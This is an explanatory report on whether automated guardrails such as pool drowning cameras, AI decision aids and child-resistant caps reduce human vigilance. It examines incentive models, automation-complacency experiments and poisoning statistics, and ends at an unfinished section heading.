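# Do Automated Guardrails Displace the Human Supervision That Used to Catch Harms?

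## What it means for a safeguard to displace supervision

An automated guardrail, or safety layer, is a device or program that blocks, flags or corrects harmful events without a person deciding each case. Examples include web filters, automated exam monitors and the models that screen posts on social networks. Institutions usually install guardrails where lifeguards, teachers, nurses or moderators already watch for the same harms. Once a guardrail is running, those people may watch less, or the institution may employ fewer of them.

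Swimming pools show the problem on a small scale. A drowning detection system uses cameras above or below the water and software that sounds an alarm when somebody lies motionless for ten or fifteen seconds. Hamburg is bringing AI assistance for lifeguards to all its indoor pools, according to n-tv's *KI für Rettungsschwimmer in allen Hamburger Hallenbädern* (2026). RLSS UK's *Industry Leaders launch new guidance on swimming pool supervision technology* reports that more than 250 British centres use some kind of pool supervision technology.

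The rules give mixed guidance on whether pools with drowning-detection cameras may use fewer lifeguards. Britain's official guidance on pool safety and the international standard for these systems, ISO 20380, both let an operator reduce staffing and observation if a risk assessment shows that safety will stay level. Yet the ISO standard also describes the systems as "not designed to reduce lifeguard supervision". *Drowning Detection Systems* (2021), by the leisure industry's trade body, ukactive, presents the two passages together. Operators have a financial reason to prefer the permissive one. *What is assistive lifeguard technology?* (2022), a guide from the WIRH, a water-safety research group, lists lower staffing costs among the systems' attractions. HSENI, Northern Ireland's safety regulator, holds in *Swimming pool supervision* (2022) that constant watching by lifeguards at the poolside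 gives the best assurance of safety.

Whether lifeguards supervised less after cameras were installed is a separate question from whether total harm rose. Harm can fall even when lifeguards are more distracted, if the cameras are good enough to more than make up for it.

For pools, the first question has a partial answer. ukactive surveyed more than 6,000 lifeguards, 540 of whom had worked with a detection system. About one in six of those 540 agreed that they concentrated less hard because of it, and one wrote, "I don't feel the need to pay as much attention". These are self-reports, with no measurement from before the cameras, and 57 percent of the same group said they would rather work with a system than without. The second question has no answer, because operators have no common way of reporting incidents, much of the evidence on rescues comes from manufacturers, and nobody can tell from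 an alarm whether the lifeguard would have acted anyway. *From Brisbane to Brimbank* (Banks, 2026) describes a Melbourne trial with 556 alerts and one rescue, which the lifeguard had started before the alert sounded. A pool in Queensland reported 3,117 alerts and six rescues, which is more encouraging, but it is unknown how many of the six a lifeguard would have missed.

In this report, human supervision means the effort people put into noticing and stopping harms. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly define human oversight of AI as people monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Their definition covers only deliberate oversight by people with an assigned role, whereas supervision here also includes a parent glancing up from a book. It refers to the effort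 and not its results, because otherwise every fall in supervision would be a loss of safety by definition. Displacement is a fall in supervision that the guardrail causes. If a pool buys cameras and loses two lifeguards to an unrelated budget cut in the same year, supervision falls but the cameras have not displaced it. Net safety compares the harm that remains with both the guardrail and people in place to the harm that remained before the guardrail was introduced.

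### Four routes

Managers can cut staff. This is the easiest form of displacement to observe because a rota records it, but hours of supervision are not the same as jobs. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating reviews inside organisations, distinguishes the two because an organisation may give the freed hours to other work. A pool that keeps all four lifeguards but sends one to mop the changing rooms has displaced supervision without dismissing anyone. The cut may also go unnoticed until the machine breaks. One lifeguard in the ukactive survey recalled not realising how much the team relied on the system until it failed for two weeks and every shift needed more people.

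Staff who keep their posts can pay less attention. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards at nuclear sites could leave the sites less secure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarised one of Sagan's mechanisms as shirking, in which each person tends to check less thoroughly as more people check the same thing. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because of upside-down switches. Psychologists use the term automation complacency when the other checker is a machine, and economists have incentive models that predict something similar. Staff can also be distracted even when they try just as hard. Each false alarm from a detection system takes a lifeguard's eyes off the water, and nearly two thirds of the lifeguards who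 had used such a system thought there were too many false alarms.

People protected by a safeguard may also take more risks because they feel safe. Sagan called this overcompensation, though it is more commonly known as risk compensation. For example, a weak swimmer might try the deep end because there are cameras. The lifeguards' supervision has not fallen, but they now have more trouble to catch. Risk compensation is harder to distinguish from a loss of supervision when the protected people were also supervising, as when a father at the poolside decides that he can look at his phone.

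Skill decays more slowly than attention and is harder to restore. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much practice to give the staff who check its work. A better automated checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker is running, so the organisation pays for less practice. In the paper's numerical illustration, staff and checker together catch 99.3 percent of errors with the most informative checker and 86.8 percent with the least informative. On the day the checker fails, those figures fall to 21.5 percent and 75.0 percent respectively. The managers in the model foresee the decay and accept it because it is cheaper, so complacency is not the cause.

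Those numbers come from assumptions, and the observational evidence is more limited. After hospitals introduced AI assistance in colonoscopy, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent before. Gan and Gan treat this as the closest clinical evidence but warn that the study design cannot separate lost skill from changes in effort or patient mix. Others make the claim more strongly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing itself weakens the abilities that oversight requires, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who reviews machine-drafted contracts for two years and writes none. The example is plausible, but the article offers no measurements of lawyers.

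### The break-even point

How much supervision can an institution afford to lose? Let people working alone catch a share *h* of harms, so that 1 − *h* get past them. Add a guardrail that catches a share *g*, and let *h′* be the share of the remainder that people still catch. The harm left over is then

(1 − *g*)(1 − *h′*).

This is the usual product formula for layered defences, which *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) applies to intrusion detectors on a network. Setting it equal to the old figure, 1 − *h*, gives the break-even point:

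*h′* = (*h* − *g*) / (1 − *g*).

Suppose people caught 80 percent of harms before the guardrail (*h* = 0.8), and the guardrail catches 50 percent (*g* = 0.5). Before the guardrail, 20 harms in every 100 got through. The guardrail now stops 50, so people must catch 30 of the other 50 to keep the total at 20, a break-even rate of 60 percent. If they still catch 80 percent, only 10 harms get through. If they catch 40 percent, 30 get through, which is 50 percent more than before the guardrail. When *g* is at least as large as *h*, the break-even rate is zero or below, and the guardrail alone does at least as well as the people did.

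The case with only 10 harms left assumes that the layers fail independently of each other, as the cyber-defence paper makes explicit, but they often don't. Suppose all 50 of the harms that the guardrail stops are easy ones that people would have caught too. People who work as hard as before will then catch 30 of the remaining 50, or 60 percent. This is the break-even point, so the guardrail has added nothing and any slackening makes things worse. The room for displacement, meaning how many more harms people can miss through slackening before the overall result is worse than without the guardrail, is the number of harms that the guardrail catches and people would have missed. Norman gives an extreme example of overlapping failure from aviation, in which a DC-10's backup hydraulic lines all ran through the one piece of fuselage that an accident destroyed.

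Overlap also makes *h′* hard to interpret. In this example, people try as hard as before, but the share they catch drops from 80 to 60 percent because the cases that reach them are harder. A falling catch rate is therefore weak evidence of displacement unless someone has checked how difficult those cases are.

Riskier behaviour multiplies the number of harmful events by a factor *k*. The remaining harm becomes *k*(1 − *g*)(1 − *h′*), and the break-even point rises to 1 − (1 − *h*) / (*k*(1 − *g*)). With the same *h* and *g*, if harmful events rise by a fifth (*k* = 1.2), people must catch two thirds of the remainder instead of 60 percent. If the events double, they must catch 80 percent, the same share they caught before the safeguard.

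A small error in *g* can change the break-even point a good deal. When ukactive sank dummies in four empty pools, the systems raised an alarm within 30 seconds for 84 percent of the positions. With swimmers in the water and a smaller, more lifelike dummy, the figure was 66 percent, and in the corners of the pools it was about half. If, for illustration, lifeguards alone would notice 90 percent of emergencies, the break-even point is 38 percent using the empty-pool result and 71 percent using the result with swimmers. A manager who planned the rota from the empty-pool test would accept lifeguards missing about six in ten of the emergencies the system missed, although the limit with swimmers in the water is about three in ten.

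### Harms outside the guardrail's coverage

A single *g* also doesn't show which kinds of harm the guardrail catches. Coverage means the kinds of harm it can detect, as opposed to those only people would notice. ISO 20380 defines a detection as the recognition of a stationary object at the bottom of the pool. Lifeguards also spot hazards at the surface and teach swimmers how to avoid accidents, and ukactive's *Swimming Pool Supervision Technology* (2025) asks operators who install cameras to make sure this preventive work continues.

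In a hypothetical set of 100 harms, 80 are of a kind the guardrail covers and 20 are not. People alone catch 70 percent of each group. When the guardrail is added, it catches 90 percent of the covered harms, and supervision falls so far that people catch only 20 percent of the harms it misses.

| | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|
| Covered harms (80) | 24 | 6.4 |
| Uncovered harms (20) | 6 | 16 |
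| All harms (100) | 30 | 22.4 |

Total misses have fallen by about a quarter, but misses of uncovered harms have risen from 6 to 16. If an uncovered harm is on average more than 1.76 times as severe as a covered one, total harm has risen, because the 10 extra uncovered harms outweigh the 17.6 covered harms avoided. Applying the break-even formula to the pooled figures would be badly misleading. The guardrail catches 72 of the 100 harms and people alone caught 70, so the formula gives a number below zero, and apparently the manager could remove all human supervision. But for the uncovered harms *g* is zero, so the break-even point is the full 70 percent.

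A safeguard's coverage can also change. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns models that omit hazards they would otherwise report when they are set to one task. A person who trusts such a model is less likely to notice the omission.

### What evidence would settle a case

A decisive study would measure supervision and harm before and after a guardrail is introduced, both where it is introduced and at comparable places without one. The earlier measurements are needed to show whether supervision fell, and the comparison group helps separate the guardrail's effect from that of changes in staffing budgets or clientele. For example, operators told ukactive that some pools improved their water quality after installing cameras, because the camera systems had performed poorly in the existing water. Clearer water also helps lifeguards, so a simple before-and-after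 count of rescues would attribute the effect of the clearer water to the software.

The measure of harm also has to be independent of the guardrail. A new detector finds incidents that nobody used to record, so recorded harm can rise while real harm falls. Hours on the rota are a partial measure of supervision because they don't capture attention or skill. Planted test cases, such as a dummy placed in the water during an ordinary shift, are a better measure. Gan and Gan propose following staff over time, repeatedly testing what they can detect unaided, and comparing the results with records of how much practice they have had.

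Such studies are rare, partly because serious harm is rare. Suppose that an average pool has one unnoticed grave emergency every twenty years. Among 250 pools, that makes 12 or 13 a year. If cameras halved that number, a comparison with 250 similar pools without cameras would show a gap of about six after one year. Even if the cameras had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one year in four. Few operators could assemble 500 pools, and fewer would let a researcher assign the cameras at random.

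Most research measures either displacement or net safety, but not both. A study of attention or staffing can show that a guardrail displaced supervision without showing whether people are safer overall. Injury counts can show whether harm rose or fell, but an unchanged count is ambiguous. The guardrail may have done nothing, or it may have prevented many injuries while inattentive staff let through just as many others.

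## Why supervisors may check less: incentives, attention and experiments

An employer can't tell from a rota how closely a lifeguard watched the water. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when the harm falls on someone else and nobody can see the effort. Bengt Holmström gave the standard analysis in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). An employer who can't see effort has to tie pay to results, which depend partly on luck. Workers who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it, so careful work costs the employer more than it would if effort were visible. Holmström also showed that an extra signal of effort, even a noisy one, can improve the contract if it carries information that the results don't.

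The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for an employer to tell from results whether a reviewer is checking its output. Suppose a machine errs on one item in ten and a check catches 80 percent of errors. Output is correct 98 percent of the time if the reviewer checks everything and 90 percent of the time if the reviewer checks nothing. If the machine errs on one item in a thousand, those figures become 99.98 and 99.9 percent. Over 10,000 items, a reviewer who checks everything will pass about two errors and one who checks nothing will pass about ten, and the employer has to find those errors to tell the two reviewers apart by their results.

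### Paying people to check an accurate machine

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School worked out what this does to pay in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). A simple version of their result takes a few lines. Let *c* be the cost of a check to the reviewer in time and effort, *p* the probability that the machine errs, and *q* the probability that a check catches an error. The employer pays a bonus *B* for each correct output. A reviewer who skips the check still collects the bonus whenever the machine is right, so the expected bonus is *B*(1 − *p*). Checking raises it to *B*(1 − *p* + *pq*) but costs *c*. Checking therefore pays only if

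*B* ≥ *c* / (*pq*).

With *c* = $2 and *q* = 0.8, the bonus rises tenfold each time the machine's error rate falls tenfold.

| Machine's error rate | Bonus needed per correct output | Errors caught per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $25 | 80 |
| 1% | $250 | 8 |
| 0.1% | $2,500 | 0.8 |

Each check still takes $2 worth of effort, but the employer pays the bonus on nearly every item because nearly every item is correct. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the employer pays about $2.5 million per 1,000 items to catch, on average, less than one error. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, a rational manager might instead delay adopting the better machine, run it unchecked and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable machine that keeps people engaged.

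A more elaborate pay formula doesn't remove the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models reviewers who choose how hard to check and whose pay can depend in almost any way on which outputs turn out to be correct. If pay is a fixed amount per correct output, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Other schemes, such as a bonus for reaching an accuracy target over a whole batch, might slow the growth. But even if reviewers don't mind risk, the cost must rise at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, so it has no ceiling. When the error rate falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, the first bound rises a hundredfold and the second threefold. Ordinary spot checks don't help either, because an employer who verifies one item in twenty must pay twenty times the bonus on each verified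 item to give the same incentive.

The result depends on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero. In the example, a $2,500 fine for each missed error would motivate the same check. A careful reviewer would still miss about two errors in 10,000 items, so the fines would average 50 cents per item, and a wage of $2.50 per item would cover both the fines and the effort. Few reviewers would accept those terms, because one missed error would wipe out the pay for 1,000 items. The threat of losing a well-paid job has a similar but milder effect. The model also leaves out conscience, which matters a lot for parents and nurses. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when the machine rarely fails, but gives no measurements.

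Employers can also respond by changing the job. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can do careful work, which always succeeds, or passable work, which succeeds with probability *r*. To get careful work, the employer must pay at least the difference in effort cost divided by 1 − *r* for a success. Suppose careful work costs the worker $10 of effort, passable work costs $6, and *r* is 0.8. The employer must then pay $20. If an AI tool cuts the two costs to $9 and $3, both kinds of work become easier, but the payment needed for careful work rises to $30. The employer may settle for a cheaper, low-effort job even when careful work would create more value overall. Supervision would then fall without any change in headcount. This result assumes that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. Fahn and colleagues base that assumption on studies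 of writing and customer support, and it may not hold for people who watch for harms.

### When fewer checks are the right number

If an error causes a loss *L*, a check prevents that loss with probability *pq* and so saves *Lpq* on average. The check isn't worth making when *Lpq* is less than its cost, *c*. With the error rate at 0.1 percent and the other numbers as before, a check breaks even when the loss is $2,500. A reviewer can therefore sensibly stop checking for $40 mistakes in parcel labels, but one who stops checking for million-dollar mistakes gives up $800 of expected benefit per item to save $2.

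The dividing line equals the bonus in the last row of the table, because a bonus of *L* makes the reviewer bear the whole loss from an error, and the reviewer then checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. The incentive problem arises for errors with losses above that line. If an error causes a loss of $10,000, a check saves $8 on average and costs $2, so it is worth doing. But the bonus would cost the employer almost $2,500 per item, while leaving every error in place costs only $10. An employer who can pay only for correct output will therefore drop the check and lose the net $6 per item it would have saved.

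How much people check also depends on how accurate they believe the machine is. Suppose an error costs $1,000, a check catches 80 percent of errors, and the machine errs on 1 percent of items, but the reviewer believes it errs on only 0.1 percent. The reviewer values a check at 80 cents and skips it, when it is worth $8. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, include such mistaken beliefs in a model of a worker who divides limited time among projects. As the AI improves, a worker who judges it correctly spends less effort on each project, completes more projects, and achieves more in total. A worker who overrates the AI cuts effort too much, and over some range a better AI leads to worse total results. A worker who underrates it still gains from improvements, but more slowly. The same fall in effort per project can therefore be efficient or harmful, depending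 on whether the worker's belief is accurate.

Correct beliefs still leave a bias towards accepting what the machine proposes, because accepting is free. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, compare accepting an AI's answer with working the problem out alone. If a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and independent work costs λ in effort, a rational person accepts the AI's answer whenever

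*P*(AI correct) ≥ *P*(person correct) − λ / (γ + β).

With a reward and a penalty of 5 cents each and effort worth 1 cent, the last term is 0.1. A person who would be right 80 percent of the time therefore accepts the answer of a machine that is right 70 percent of the time. Higher stakes shrink this gap, which suggests that the bias is weaker where a mistake has serious consequences for the person checking. This is less reassuring where the consequences fall on someone else, such as a patient or a child.

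### Audits and planted errors

Holmström's point about extra signals suggests a remedy, which is to find a measure that shows effort better than the final output does. An employer could plant errors in the files and record whether the reviewer catches them. This is a better signal than how long the reviewer keeps each file open, because reviewers can open files without reading them.

Suppose the employer plants errors in 5 percent of items and pays the same bonus for a correct output on those items as on any other. The chance that an item contains an error rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent, and the bonus needed falls from $2,500 to about $49. That is still a lot to pay on almost every item for $2 of effort. Yin and colleagues propose paying the bonus only when the reviewer corrects a planted error. In the example this bonus must be $50, regardless of the machine's own error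 rate. A careful reviewer earns it on only four items in 100, so it costs the employer an average of $2 per item.

Planted errors let the employer pay reviewers more often than a bounty on real errors would, and the employer knows the right answers in advance. A bounty of $2,500 per real error would also cost $2 per item on average, but the reviewer would go through 1,250 items, on average, for each payment instead of about 25, and somebody would have to establish that each reported error was real.

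The scheme works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from the machine's own. Yin and colleagues suggest altering some of the machine's answers or reusing past mistakes that people have already corrected. Past mistakes look more natural but are in limited supply. The employer also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the output. A reviewer who learns to look for the planted kinds may overlook others, so the method protects best against errors somebody has already thought of. In Yin and colleagues' tests, the scheme cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 percent on survey data and 70 percent on protein data. The reviewers in those tests were simulated and behaved as the model assumes, so the savings are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

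Holstein and colleagues tested changes in pay on 180 participants, who classified 30 distorted photographs with an AI's advice. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. Another earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 pence if they had chosen to solve the image independently. The last group earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 6 pence for correct independent work on images where the AI's confidence was low. The bonus limited to low-confidence images reduced over-reliance on the AI and improved results. The bonus for independent work on any image led participants to chase the extra payment, which reduced their accuracy.

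Targeting can also make the Bastani and Cachon problem much smaller. Suppose the machine errs on 0.1 percent of all items, but all of its errors fall within a marked 2 percent. The error rate within that group is 5 percent, so a $50 bonus is enough, and the average cost over all items is about $1. Knowledge at Wharton therefore recommends machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. The approach fails when a machine gives a wrong answer with high confidence, because nobody then has a reason to check it.

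Airports have long used planted errors in baggage screening, a practice called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as if the object were real and is then told that it was artificial. Supervisors learn what share of these images each screener detects, which they could not measure with real threats because those are far too rare. The images also give screeners something to find, which matters even for those who are trying hard.

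### Attention when little goes wrong

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated automation complacency in 1993 with a simulated cockpit, where participants monitored an automated engine system while steering and managing fuel. Participants noticed far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task. Participants with several tasks had apparently shifted their attention away from the system that seemed not to need monitoring.

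This overlaps with the economic account, since paying attention takes effort and a reliable machine gives people less reason to make it. But a large enough reward for catching failures should solve the problem if incentives are the only cause, whereas it will help less if people misjudge how often the machine fails or can't keep up their attention for hours. According to Qi and Wang's summary of a 2010 evidence review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, people who rely on imperfect aids both miss problems that the aid fails to report and act on its wrong advice.

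Rarity also makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. They gave up on each picture sooner when tools were rare.

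A filter that works well creates these conditions for the people behind it. If 1,000 of 10,000 bags contain a prohibited item, screeners working alone would miss 160 of them at the 2005 miss rates. If a filter first removes 909 of the dangerous bags, only about 1 percent of the remaining bags are dangerous. The screeners then miss 30 percent of the 91 dangerous bags left, or about 27. At their earlier miss rate of 16 percent, they would have missed about 15. The rare-target effect nearly doubles the misses, but the total is still far below the original 160.

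The calculation is less reassuring for harms the filter can't detect. If ten of the 91 remaining items are of this kind, they were there before the filter too. Screeners would have missed one or two of them then and would miss three now. This assumes that the miss rate depends on how common dangerous items are overall, and that the remaining items are no harder to see.

Psychologists disagree about how much of the rare-target effect comes from failing to see the target. In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let searchers correct their last response, and most of the extra misses disappeared. They concluded that people habitually pressed "nothing there" and often noticed the target a moment too late. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that searchers still missed some rare targets when they could correct their responses, and that newly trained airport screeners showed the effect too.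 Short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection afterwards. On either view, giving reviewers a button to undo their last decision is a simple precaution.

### The recruiter experiment

The theories so far predict that a better machine will make people less careful. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this with 181 professional recruiters hired through a freelancing platform. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided which applicants had the mathematical ability for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's real score. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

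He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, or with one that was right about 75 percent, about 85 percent or 100 percent of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The figures below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check and adjust for differences between recruiters.

| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Followed the AI | Seconds per application |
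|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 53% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 74% | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 85% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application than those with the stronger one, and made slightly better decisions. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also measured accuracy by combining each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a ten-point scale. On this measure, recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The number of clicks on each application, his other measure of effort, didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

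The experiment is weaker evidence of displacement than its title suggests. Displacement would mean that recruiters with the stronger AI made less effort than recruiters with none. They spent 1.4 seconds less per application, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the time gap between the two AI groups arose because recruiters with the weaker AI spent ten seconds longer than those with no AI. This may show that people pay more attention when warned that the machine is often wrong, but it does not show that a good machine makes them pay less.

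The rates at which recruiters followed the AI's recommendations are also puzzling. If the averages in the table are right, recruiters with the weaker AI must have overruled about 95 percent of its mistakes but only about a third of its correct recommendations. It would be surprising if they could tell the two apart that well when they judged only 72 percent of applications correctly without help.

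Jason Collins, who writes on behavioural economics, objects in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) to the lesson that readers have drawn. The stronger AI was right 85 percent of the time by itself, but recruiters who used it were right only 74 percent of the time. Collins argues that the recruiters intervened too much and that the employer would have done best to remove them. He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions described the stronger AI as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as having performed "well" with "some", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages. He is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

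His objection points to a limit of the break-even formula, which assumes that people only add to what the guardrail catches, as a lifeguard does by watching for swimmers the cameras have missed. The recruiters could also undo correct decisions. With the stronger AI, wrong decisions rose from 15 in 100 to about 26 after people reviewed them. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, reports something similar from simulations, in which a person and a machine together can do worse than either alone once the drawbacks of working together are included. But Collins's remedy suits this task better than it would many others, because the task had a single goal and a known right answer, and the AI had already performed well against that answer. An employer who removed the recruiters would also lose anyone able to notice that the AI had started to go wrong.

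### When effort falls and accuracy rises

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised January 2026) reports a larger experiment that measured effort and accuracy with and without a machine's help. Online participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, and their chance of winning a $20 prize rose with their accuracy. The machine was OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access. The researchers had adjusted its predictions so that, for example, 70 percent of the statements it gave a 70 percent chance of being true were true.

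The first stage measured how the accuracy of 1,501 people varied with the prediction they were shown. The researchers used the results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested these on 2,000 new participants. In some arrangements, the machine decided the cases where its confidence was high, and people saw only the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
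|---|---|---|
| People, without predictions | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with predictions | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| Machine alone | 73.3% | None |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people with predictions | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Machine if confident, otherwise people without predictions | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

People put in less effort when they were shown the predictions. The share of statements for which they consulted an outside source fell from 69 to 63 percent, and the time they spent fell by about 8 percent. The drop was largest when the machine's predictions were confident. In the first stage, people spent about 40 percent less time on statements that the machine rated certainly true than on those it rated equally likely to be true or false. Accuracy still rose by 3.4 points, because the information in the predictions improved accuracy more than the lost effort reduced it. The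 researchers estimate that the reduced effort barely changed the quality of people's own judgement overall, but that on statements the machine rated probably false, it lowered the chance that a participant's own information pointed to the right answer by 2.7 points.

Agarwal and colleagues note that this reduction in effort is much smaller than the nearly 40 percent in the recruiter experiment. But the recruiter figure compares a strong AI with a weak one, while the fact-checking figure compares having predictions with having none, which is closer to what happens when an institution installs a guardrail.

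Letting the machine decide the confident cases displaced much more effort. Average human time fell by more than half, and wrong answers fell from about 31 in 100 to 25. Participants had often overruled the machine on those cases, though they would have done better to follow it. The researchers attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they had found out themselves, and only slightly to distrust of the machine. The mixed arrangement beat the machine alone by 1.6 points because people still contributed on the uncertain cases.

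These results show that supervision can fall a long way while accuracy improves, but the machine in this task was wrong more than a quarter of the time, so participants had plenty of errors to find. In the first stage, they also learned the right answer after every statement. Someone watching for one failure in a thousand has neither advantage. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even though a missed overdose does more damage than a false sentence about a football club.

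### Feeling responsible

Most supervisors don't earn a bonus for each harm they prevent. They watch partly because they would feel responsible if something went wrong, and some guardrails may weaken that feeling. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, an alarm sounded, the video stopped, and six actions appeared. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. The safe action remained available in every emergency except the last, where every action led to a crash so that all participants experienced a failure.

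Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. They also felt they had understood less and contributed less to what happened, but they decided faster and more accurately. Neither responsibility nor accuracy differed significantly among participants with two, four or all six actions, so restricting the actions had no measurable safety benefit unless it left only one.

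Faas and colleagues see a dilemma here, because one reason for putting a person in charge is to have somebody who is responsible. But the participants who felt less responsible were arguably right, because they could only press the one available button or reject it. Across all the groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Whether people who feel less responsible also watch less closely matters more for supervision. The drone task couldn't test this, because an alarm announced every emergency and nobody had to notice one unaided.

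## Child-resistant caps and what parents did

Parents have to notice for themselves when a toddler can reach medicine, such as a bottle on a bedside table. No alarm warns them, they get no reward for noticing, and if they miss it, the child is the one who gets hurt. Child-resistant caps are the oldest well-studied case of a guardrail added to this kind of supervision. The caps, which usually open with a push and a turn, block most small children whether or not a parent is in the room.

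Until the early 1970s, aspirin poisoned young American children more often than any other substance. In 1972 it became the first substance that manufacturers had to sell with child-resistant caps, according to *National Poison Prevention Week Reminds Consumers To Protect Young Children From Poisons* (1981) from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that administers the rules. By 1980 regulators had extended the rules to prescription drugs and to household products such as oven cleaner and antifreeze.

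### The lulling effect

In 1984 the economist W. Kip Viscusi argued that the caps had made parents less careful. He tested whether national poisoning rates for children under five shifted after 1972 in a way that earlier trends and sales could not explain. Aspirin poisonings showed no significant shift. Poisonings from analgesics (painkillers as a whole) rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980, and growing sales did not explain 47 percent of that rise. Viscusi concluded that the rule had led to 3,500 extra poisonings a year, according to a passage reprinted in Wichita Liberty's blog post *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*. The unexplained rise of about 0.19 per 1,000 gives a similar figure, about 3,200 a year, when applied to the roughly 17 million American children under five at the time.

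Viscusi called the loss of caution the lulling effect. Parents who believe a bottle is childproof may leave it within reach, and parents who find the cap awkward may leave it off. The carelessness can spread to other products. A parent who stops locking the medicine cupboard because the aspirin has a child-resistant cap also exposes the child to everything else in it. Some relaxation would be rational, as the economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 about drivers of safer cars, but Viscusi thought the effect was too large to be explained that way and suspected that parents overrated the caps.

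Viscusi inferred from the poisoning rates that parents had become less careful. National totals don't record parents' behaviour, so "parental irresponsibility" was his explanation for a gap between the predicted and actual numbers. In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), he extended the analysis to other products with caps and again found no downward shift in poisonings. He acknowledged that he could not separate the rule's exact contribution from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s.

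### Did aspirin poisonings fall?

*Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children* also counted poisonings, but it compared the years before and after the rule and got a very different answer. Using reports from poison control centres and national health statistics, it estimated that two to three years after the rule, poisonings had fallen by 45 to 55 percent for baby aspirin and 40 to 45 percent for other aspirin products.

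Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline. In *Let the Market Protect Consumer Safety*, a commentary hostile to the rule, Hood (1990) accepts that aspirin poisonings fell but points out that they had been falling since the 1950s. Palmisano (1981), in *Targeted Intervention in the Control of Accidental Drug Overdoses by Children*, reports that aspirin ingestions among under-fives fell by 41 percent between 1972 and 1975. A steady earlier trend could explain that drop only if ingestions had already been falling by about 16 percent a year. Palmisano's figures imply that preschool deaths from all poisons fell by about 5 percent a year between 1963 and 1972. Deaths from all poisons are a loose guide to aspirin ingestions, but the comparison suggests that the earlier trend does not explain the whole drop.

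At almost the same time as the 1972 cap rule, industry and the Food and Drug Administration agreed to limit packages of flavoured baby aspirin to 36 tablets, so a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of the two measures. Viscusi's method could instead understate the caps' benefit. Manufacturers had begun to adopt hard-to-open caps voluntarily in 1965, according to *Prevention of Accidental Childhood Injuries* (1988), a chapter by the US Office of Technology Assessment. If those early caps worked, part of their benefit is in the trend that Viscusi used as his baseline, and the 1972 rule would look less effective than the caps themselves were.

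The counts were also poor. Palmisano described the reports that poison centres sent to the national clearinghouse as generally unverified, incomplete and "capricious". This weakens any estimate based on them, including favourable ones.

### Poisonings and deaths

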